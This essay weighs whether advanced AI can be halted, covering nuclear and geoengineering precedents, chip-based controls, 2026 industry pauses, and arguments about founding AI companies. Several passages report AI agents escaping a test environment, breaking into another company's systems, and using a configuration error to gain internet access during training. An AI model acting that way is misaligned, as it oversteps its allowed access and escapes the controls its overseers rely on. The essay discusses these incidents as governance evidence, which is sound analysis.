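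Italy closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to phase out its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths from air pollution each year. The country gained about $0.2 billion a year from avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

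Italy and Germany halted nuclear power and the United States delayed it, but France did neither and gets about 70 percent of its electricity from it. This seems to support step 2, but Heninger argues that American regulation slowed research elsewhere too, since countries that build reactors today still use designs developed before 1970. Rick Korzekwa, who summed up the three case studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, suggests one reason. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, so blocking new plants also keeps them from learning this.

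It is less clear how strong the temptation was. Heninger estimates that under better rules the United States could save $16 billion a year by switching a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear power, but would save very little by switching from natural gas. Many of the other benefits, such as cleaner air, don't go to the plant's owner. Korzekwa thinks this uncertainty about who could capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

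Restraint on nuclear power may also be weakening. The Carnegie Endowment's *New Nuclear Responsibility* (2025) describes surging interest in nuclear power among technology companies that want electricity for AI. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) reports that policy initiatives would reduce oversight so that companies can build plants faster. If these initiatives succeed, competition in AI will have loosened the limits on nuclear power.

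### How AI compares

AI looks hardest to restrain in terms of its economic and strategic value. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes show that military promise doesn't make a technology unstoppable. But Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, might not work, and earned nothing along the way. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argued that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, which would make regulation harder to pass than it was for nuclear power. Heninger replies to this kind of argument that policymakers don't know AI will bring the promised riches, only that somebody is telling them it will.

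A dangerous technology is also easier to give up when it has a substitute. A country without nuclear power can burn gas, and one without biological weapons can rely on other weapons. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a substitute for AGI, which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable but lacks that full combination. If such tools could cure diseases and automate drudgery, much less would be lost by giving up AGI. But a company with a powerful general tool may only need to make it more autonomous to reach AGI, so the substitute could bring developers closer to what the ban forbids.

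Agreement that a technology is harmful has often come from scientists. Geoengineering includes proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), a taboo kept papers on the subject to one or two a year until a prominent scientist broke it in 2006. By 2009, researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. A taboo like that would be hard to create in AI, because many researchers have already built careers in the field. They also disagree about the danger, as Grace's survey found. Accidents can change opinion quickly, but people may draw the wrong lesson from them. Many people took Chernobyl as a reason to have no reactors at all, though Korzekwa thinks it was a good argument for safer ones.

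AI may also leave much less room for failure. Heninger counts about ten countries with nuclear weapons, many fewer than could have built them, so non-proliferation has partly succeeded. If one uncontrolled AI system could threaten the whole world, the same record with AI would be a disaster. Korzekwa warns that matching the success of nuclear regulation might therefore not be enough.

### Chips and data centres

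The best reason to think governments could control AI is that developers need a lot of specialised hardware. Heninger notes that only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work at several stages of the supply chain. Governments could therefore regulate a small number of suppliers instead of every programmer, an advantage that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks.

Aguirre would build on it with limits on the total computation that developers may use to train a model and on how fast anyone may run it. He also wants strict liability for companies that build the most dangerous systems, so that they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence. An agreement based on his proposals might work like this:

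1. Chip makers record who buys each advanced chip.
2. Data-centre operators report how much computation they use for training and for running models.
3. Security features in the chips certify those totals and can enforce the limits.
4. Inspectors compare the reports with sales records, electricity use and what they find on site.
5. Governments cut off new chips to anyone who breaks the rules.

Inspectors wouldn't have to find every missing chip, as long as they found large clusters in time. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that. A data centre with 100,000 chips would do 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Somebody with 5,000 hidden chips would need about 19 months. In the two-developer game, evidence from such inspections could let each side trust the other to pause.

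Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, while a half-built nuclear plant is obvious. Certified records from the chips could help if the chips' security features were hard to defeat. The records would help less with models already trained, because people can copy those as easily as other software. A limit on computation could still restrict how fast anyone ran them.

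Aguirre says the technical pieces are practical but the political will is missing. That will may be weaker in a country that depends on foreign chips, since it may see the agreement as a way to keep it behind. If it built its own chip factories in response, the supply chain would become harder to control.

### What if AI needs fewer chips?

Limits on hardware weaken as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. In a little over four years, the 5,000 hidden chips that now need 19 months could train it in about a month. If the requirement halves only every four years, reaching that point would take about 17 years. Regulators could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but the lower limit would cover many data centres that do ordinary work.

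Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries. That seems plausible if a pause removes the prospect of profit, but less so if existing AI systems can do much of the research themselves. Aguirre writes that AI is already contributing more and more to its own improvement. Much of the progress might therefore continue during a pause if developers could still use today's best models for AI research. This is a reason for an agreement to limit how developers run models as well as how they train them.

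If a personal computer were eventually enough, controlling a few factories wouldn't help much. Heninger quotes Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, two critics of an indefinite pause, who fear that enforcing one would require a worldwide police state or bring permanent tyranny. Heninger answers that ordinary regulation stopped new nuclear plants in the United States for decades while the rest of society carried on. He also argues that research usually doesn't move abroad when one country regulates it, because innovation tends to happen in a few places that are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

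Most of Heninger's historical evidence is for global pauses of about fifty years, and he says there is much less for a thousand-year pause. He doubts that a police state would last longer than normal regulation, because any institution has to persuade the next generation that it is worth keeping.

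## What has happened when people tried to pause or slow AI?

Since 2023, people have tried several times to pause or slow AI. Some companies have temporarily stopped part of their own work, and some of their leaders have asked the whole industry to slow down together. Nobody has come close to a worldwide halt, and only that would directly contradict step 1. The smaller efforts still show how much developers will give up when they think a rival might not.

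### Two open letters

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell and Musk. No leading developer agreed to the pause, no government imposed one, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

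The letter shows that asking isn't enough. It is much weaker evidence about what a law could do, because nobody passed one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying how to control them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about research on the models themselves, but people could have spent the six months on other things, such as developing ways to check whether a rival has paused. Those methods don't depend much on how capable the current models are, and employees of AI companies were still asking for them in 2026.

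In October 2025, the same institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 100,000 people signed. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This is closer to a pause than a halt, because it has conditions for ending. But scientists might not reach a consensus for decades, or ever, in which case the pause would become a halt. The prohibition would also be narrower than an end to AI, much like Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, because companies could go on building less capable systems.

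### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

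If every developer followed this rule, a pause would be least likely in a close race, when it was most needed. Only one developer at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, and nobody would have one then, so everyone could carry on with inadequate safeguards. But a company that kept the old promise while others raced would get the worst payoff in the two-developer game and might lose the lead to a less careful developer. The change shows that a developer publicly committed to caution believed step 2 strongly enough to act on it, but not that step 2 is true.

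In June, Anthropic made another pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the software blog Tech Trenches. The blogger dismissed it as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That seems too harsh to me as a general view of conditional promises. In the version of the game where the risk of disaster is high, a mutual pause is stable, and "I will if you will" is a natural way to reach it. The difficulty is the number of developers who have to agree. If five developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all five accept is only 33 percent.

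In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not yet asking anyone to change the pace of development.

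The signatories therefore accepted step 2 but not step 1. They thought no company could slow down alone, but that better tools might let all of them do it together. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had already proposed one such arrangement, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails.

### The first pauses

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both later paused some of their own work. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table also includes two later pauses.

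| Announced | Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
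| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. Reinforcement learning usually comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. A company that pauses one stage can often continue with the other, or with smaller experiments.

On 19 August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, observed that the frontier seemed "sort of paused". He compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake, but acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. Drivers obey a yellow flag partly because officials can punish them if they don't. Two companies were pausing different work that month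 for their own reasons, and neither could make anyone else join in.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei asked for a more organised slowdown in September, in the same essay in which he rejected the 2023 pause. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is a guess, but it explains why he thought a slowdown had become urgent.

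His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second step needs government help because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination would be legally challenging. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so companies that want to slow down together may need permission.

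He said pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress. He thought even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI more reliable.

According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also supported giving independent evaluators access. Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

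These replies showed that rivals could at least agree in public, which few people would have expected in 2023. But no developer announced a common date, a limit on training or a penalty for going ahead. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation carried by EconoTimes, raised the possibility that the call was a strategic retreat. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics' fear that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the largest developers just as others were trying to catch up.

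Whether a slowdown would help the leading AI companies depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, smaller companies get more time to catch up. The leaders gain if the rules also hold back smaller companies, or if only large companies can afford to comply. A frontier developer might sincerely want a slowdown for safety and also prefer the version that protects its position.

### OpenAI's September pause

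Eight days after Amodei published his essay, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Unlike the August pauses, which had affected particular training runs, this one stopped much of the company's most advanced work.

OpenAI used the pause to set teams of AI agents to attack its own training environments. Its engineers had kept some outside connections for purposes such as logging, and the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", according to the company's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. It then resumed training, but decided to train its frontier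 models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards.

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had used the pause to fix a specific problem, so it had an answer to Amodei's question about what to do with the extra time.

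OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on OpenAI's announcements, could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI restarted. OpenAI hadn't promised anyone such an arrangement, but the delay shows how an informal slowdown could go wrong when companies don't tell each other what they are doing.

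According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This is a counterexample to the idea that companies release whatever they can sell. It is weaker evidence against step 1, because OpenAI had already trained the model and could apply what it had learned to the next one.

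### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. His main reasons were to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and to make its weights harder to steal. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to a specific security incident. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's September pause, which followed an obvious failure.

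Anthropic continued smaller internal research projects during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company had moved dozens of technical staff, many from the teams that train models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It said it would delay pretraining further if its safeguards weren't good enough in January.

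Anthropic also began testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones.

Such a wait slows progress more when each model takes less time to build. Suppose a developer needs each new model to build the next, and building one takes 180 days. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 194 days and slows progress by about 7 percent, while a 90-day wait slows it by a third. If automated research cuts the building time to 30 days, the 14-day wait slows progress by 32 percent and the 90-day wait by 75 percent. A fixed wait therefore has the largest effect when AI is improving fastest. Developers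 could reduce the effect by doing the research with an older model during the wait.

Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's steps amount to much. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are ready. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. The blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. I find that persuasive and think the delay is probably real, but we have only Anthropic's word for how long it is.

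OpenAI published its own proposals, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's announcement. The company calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. It also wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is a single number, but two companies can compare theirs only if they use the same text and divide it up in the same way. A model could also become more dangerous by getting better at using tools, without predicting text any better.

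### What governments did

Proposals for an industry-wide slowdown cannot go very far without governments, and the American president opposed one. In late September, Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). A few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies would police themselves.

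Trump's refusal makes a halt unlikely in the near future, but he or a later president could decide differently. Whether a government is unwilling or unable to halt AI may not matter much to someone deciding whether to campaign for a halt this year, since either would block a treaty, but it matters more to someone planning for the next decade.

After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither country promised to slow its AI development. The talks could lead to an agreement to do so, but so far they are evidence only that the two governments see a common danger worth discussing.

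Fear of China is also one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete stop. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely.

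Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first reason seems to be about America or Anthropic pausing while China continues. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. This is a good question because the other two reasons aren't about feasibility. If Amodei would reject even a worldwide pause, the main disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting.

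It is also unclear how fast China would advance while America slowed down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that pacing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Joy reported the same reasoning about biological weapons. The argument about AI holds only to the extent that Chinese developers rely on American models, and it would be weaker if they took the lead.

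### Did competitors get ahead?

There is no good public evidence that a competitor overtook OpenAI or Anthropic because of a pause. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after that pause began, but it must have trained the model before OpenAI stopped and would presumably have released it even without the pause.

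The closest thing to an estimate of how much ground a company might lose by holding back comes from an earlier delay at Anthropic. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei said that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". However, this was a delay in releasing a model, and Amodei was defending his company's record when he wrote about it.

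Investors didn't seem alarmed by the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

The pauses were probably too short to have visible effects. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by four months and the rival keeps working at the same speed. An 11-day pause would use up about 9 percent of the lead, and a six-week pause about a third. A year-long pause would be three times as long as the lead. It isn't surprising that companies accept the two shorter pauses, and this is poor evidence that any of them would accept a year-long pause on its own.

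### Do these events refute the inevitability argument?

People who think AI can be stopped have some reason to be encouraged. Developers interrupted valuable work though no law required it, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to sell. Leaders of competing companies agreed that the pace should be slower. None of this should have happened if competition were as strong as some versions of the argument suggest. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to the same. That position is hard to reconcile with the view that a developer has no reason to stop because someone else will carry on.

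Supporters of the inevitability argument can reply that every pause was temporary and partial. The companies mostly stopped to fix problems and then continue. Anthropic had dropped its firmer promise months earlier. The American president refused to slow down, and no government made its developers stop. On this reading, the companies were adjusting how they built advanced AI, which is what the argument's supporters recommend.

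I think the second reading is more accurate about step 1, because nobody in 2026 stopped the development of advanced AI or seriously tried to. A five-year pause would be about 166 times as long as OpenAI's in September, and it would need the cooperation of companies and governments that have so far agreed only to talk. But the events do count against the claim that competition leaves developers no room to slow down at all. They also don't support the strong form of the argument, because we can't say a ban has failed when no government has tried to enforce one.

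Better evidence against the practical form of the argument would be two rivals stopping the same kind of work at the same time, each because the other had stopped, and each able to check that the other had. OpenAI and Anthropic did not do this in 2026.

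## If AI cannot be halted, should effort go to safety and governance?

If the practical form of step 1 is right and no likely coalition will halt the development of advanced AI, then according to step 4, people who worry about that development should try to shape it. They have taken this to mean three things: paying for safety research, building rules and institutions, and building advanced AI themselves before someone less careful does. Research and rules could be worthwhile even if a halt were possible, but building AI makes sense only if several further claims are true.

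### What people did with the conclusion

The Future of Life Institute drafted the open letter of January 2015 and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at first. An accompanying 12-page document set out research problems, such as how to check that engineers have built a system correctly and how to fix it if they haven't. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, and by July it had chosen 37 projects to share about $7 million.

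Nobody had to think AI was unstoppable to sign that letter, since research on control would also be useful during a pause.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired an international report on AI safety, argues for regulation in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He is answering people who say that the genie is out of the bottle, so regulation is pointless. He accepts that researchers may already have found most of the scientific principles needed for AGI. But he denies that this is a reason to let market and geopolitical competition decide everything else, because even reducing the probability of a catastrophe would be a win. He suggests that regulators could rely on competing non-profits to design tests of dangerous capabilities. Laws could set out broad principles, as he says American aviation law does, so that the regulator can adapt when the technology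 changes. Governments could also make AI companies give independent scientists and civil society seats on their boards.

Bengio wants this work to start early because laws and treaties can take years or decades. But he doesn't accept step 1 either. He thinks a treaty might fail but is still worth trying, if governments see a common interest in it and can verify compliance. Most of the institutions he wants would also be needed for a halt. A regulator that can inspect a data centre and refuse permission for a training run can stop that run, so building institutions to shape AI may unintentionally make a halt more feasible.

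He also argues that if everyone cooperated perfectly, people could avoid any experiment that risked creating an uncontrolled AGI, so solving the control problem would no longer be absolutely necessary. But a perfect solution to the control problem would still leave the political problem, which is a reason not to devote everything to technical research.

The third conclusion, to build advanced AI oneself, led people to found companies. Altman made a version of this case to Musk in an email in 2015, months before they founded OpenAI. Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI, has described its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests another reason to build advanced AI, that some safety research needs powerful models. But a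 researcher needs only access to such a model and does not have to own the company that makes it.

Some funders tried to combine these approaches. In 2017, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critical essay written soon afterwards, reports that this was the largest grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, and larger than its recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined. According to the essay, Open Philanthropy apparently didn't think OpenAI was short of money, but hoped Karnofsky would be a good influence there. The grant's value therefore depended largely on how much influence one board member would have.

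### How low a chance of a halt is too low?

The low odds of a halt are not enough to settle where effort should go, though supporters of step 4 often treat them as if they were. Some invented numbers illustrate why.

Suppose a halt has a 5 percent chance of happening, and one unit of safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if somebody builds advanced AI. The safety work makes no difference if the halt happens, so its expected gain is 0.95 points. The same unit of effort could instead go toward a halt. If the risk from building advanced AI is 20 percent and a halt avoids all of it, each point added to the chance of a halt cuts the overall risk by 0.2 points. The unit would therefore have to raise the chance of a halt by 4.75 points to do as much good as the safety work. If the risk is 80 percent, it would have to raise the chance by only about 1.2 points.

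| Risk of catastrophe if advanced AI is built | Rise in the chance of a halt needed to match one unit of safety work |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 points |
| 20% | 4.75 points |
| 50% | 1.9 points |
| 80% | 1.2 points |

In general, the rise needed in the chance of a halt is (1 − *c*) × *k* ÷ *r*, where *c* is the present chance of a halt, *k* is the cut in risk from a unit of safety work, and *r* is the risk if somebody builds the technology. The present chance of a halt has little effect. At 20 percent risk, lowering it from 5 percent to 1 percent changes the rise needed from 4.75 points to 4.95.

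Even if a halt has only a 5 percent chance, that alone isn't a reason to prefer safety work. The choice depends on how much additional effort toward a halt would raise that chance. The chance might be low because governments have rejected every good proposal, in which case more effort may be useless, or because hardly anyone has tried, in which case it may help.

The estimate of risk matters much more. Bengio cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5 percent. For someone who agrees, a unit of effort would have to raise the chance of a halt by 19 points, and it is hard to believe any campaign could do that. At the other extreme, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 percent to maybe 2 percent. He was answering Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar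 at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had asked whether such research was worth doing at all and who reports the answer in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt's own guess was a rise from 1 in a trillion to 2 in a trillion.

Yampolskiy offered his figures as a defence of safety research, but by those figures, working for a halt is the better choice if the same effort would raise the chance of one by just one percentage point. By Hunt's figures, almost any increase in that chance would be enough. Both men were guessing, and Hunt's certainty that nobody can solve the control problem goes well beyond the evidence, but his call for a global pause does follow from his premises.

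The calculation leaves out what people would lose by never building advanced AI. Suppose that loss is as bad as five points of catastrophic risk. At 20 percent risk, a halt is then worth 15 points, and the rise needed goes from 4.75 points to 6.3. At 5 percent risk, a halt is worth nothing, so there is no reason to work for one even if success were certain. At 80 percent risk, the rise needed barely changes. The lost benefits therefore make little difference for people who expect a catastrophe, but they may determine whether a halt is worth pursuing for people who think one unlikely.

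Effort can also be divided between safety work and campaigning for a halt. The best safety projects probably get funding first, so later effort does less good, and the same is true of campaigning. Because so few people have worked seriously on a halt, the first efforts might do an unusual amount of good, or might quickly show that campaigning has no effect.

Safety work and slowing down can also make each other more valuable. If safety researchers cut the risk by two percentage points a year until somebody builds advanced AI, a one-year delay reduces it by two points. If better funding doubles their yearly progress, the same delay reduces it by four. Delay can also make safety work more valuable, since a new team that needs five years to finish anything useful is worth funding only if it has that long. Amodei's question about what people would do with extra time is therefore a good reason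 to fund safety research before a pause. The prospect of a pause is also a good reason to fund research that takes a long time.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

People who join or found AI companies usually rely on step 2. Politicians defend selling weapons to oppressive governments similarly, saying the victims would be no better off without the sale. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and thinks it will often fail to justify the sales.

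The British philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote the classic discussion of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer could say the same, yet he thinks the excuse is very difficult to answer for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that such a person faces a problem when many acts together have bad results but no single act makes a difference, because there seems to be no act to condemn.

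Glover first responds to people who treat a tiny difference as no difference. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 villagers are about to eat, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 plates, which hold 100 beans apiece. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave with a clear conscience. But they have still eaten all the food, and the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

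Some work on AI has effects that are hard to notice individually but large in total. If 500 researchers each bring advanced AI forward by a day, none of them can point to any effect, but together they remove more than 16 months in which other people could have prepared. If that time was valuable, each researcher has used up one five-hundredth of it, so "my work hardly matters" is a bad excuse.

A weapons scientist can argue that refusing a job would make no difference, since a replacement would do all of the same work. A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover isn't satisfied with this test, and describes David Lyons's argument that a proper description of the action has to include what other people will do. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever someone else would otherwise take it, and the answer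 is the same as for one scientist. Versions of the test that ignore other people's behaviour can lead to terrible decisions. A state in a balance of threats might disarm because it would be good if all states did, and its rivals might then destroy it. A developer that paused without checking on its rivals would be reasoning in a similar way.

Glover thinks the side effects of taking the job are a more promising consideration. The scientist could look for more useful work, whereas the rival candidates probably don't choose work for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues. It also leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job while secretly planning to do it slowly would require constant deception, which is hard to confine to one part of a person's life.

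Side effects can add up when people influence one another, in what Glover calls spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, others trust it less, so even fewer buy it. Resignations from an AI company might spread this way, and so might the belief that every serious researcher has to work at such a company.

These considerations apply to AI jobs, but less clearly. A safety researcher inside an AI company may be able to change how it builds its models, while Glover's scientist can only make a bad project less efficient. Insiders can also campaign with some authority. The 1,224 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 would probably have attracted less attention if they had already quit, although some people surely found it odd that they kept building what they wanted to slow. Glover admits that side effects don't always count against taking the job. A scientist with little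 influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept. That exception hardly applies to the founders of AI companies, who tend to be among the best-known people in the field and could easily find other work.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on Glover's paper, reports that Glover believes an action isn't wrong if it genuinely makes no difference. He also discusses the danger that people taught this principle could use bad versions of it to excuse terrible behaviour. One proposed solution is for the few who understand the principle to keep it quiet. AI founders have done the opposite by announcing it. Anyone who wants to start an AI company can now use the same reasoning, and nearly every founder will sincerely believe that other developers are less careful.

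Replacement is also a poor description of what a founder does. A weapons scientist who accepts a job fills a post that would otherwise go to the next candidate, but someone who founds an AI company adds one to those that already exist. "Someone else will do it anyway" is then true whether or not the founder goes ahead, and if the founder does, both of them do it.

### One more competitor

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* turns this into an objection to OpenAI itself. It argues that before OpenAI existed, the British AI company DeepMind had a comfortable enough lead to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. With a credible rival close behind, even a well-meaning one, DeepMind had less room to pause, which made it more dangerous than it would have been alone.

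The author considered it more likely that neither company's work was very relevant to superintelligence. In that case, the author wrote, sharing ordinary AI research would be good for the world, and OpenAI would do less direct harm but would take money, attention and talented people away from the groups working on the long-run problem. With hindsight, the worry about competition looks more important, since OpenAI became one of the leading developers. We don't know that DeepMind would have used a longer lead to be careful, since it faced investors' expectations and its parent company, Google, had commercial aims. Another rival might also have appeared anyway.

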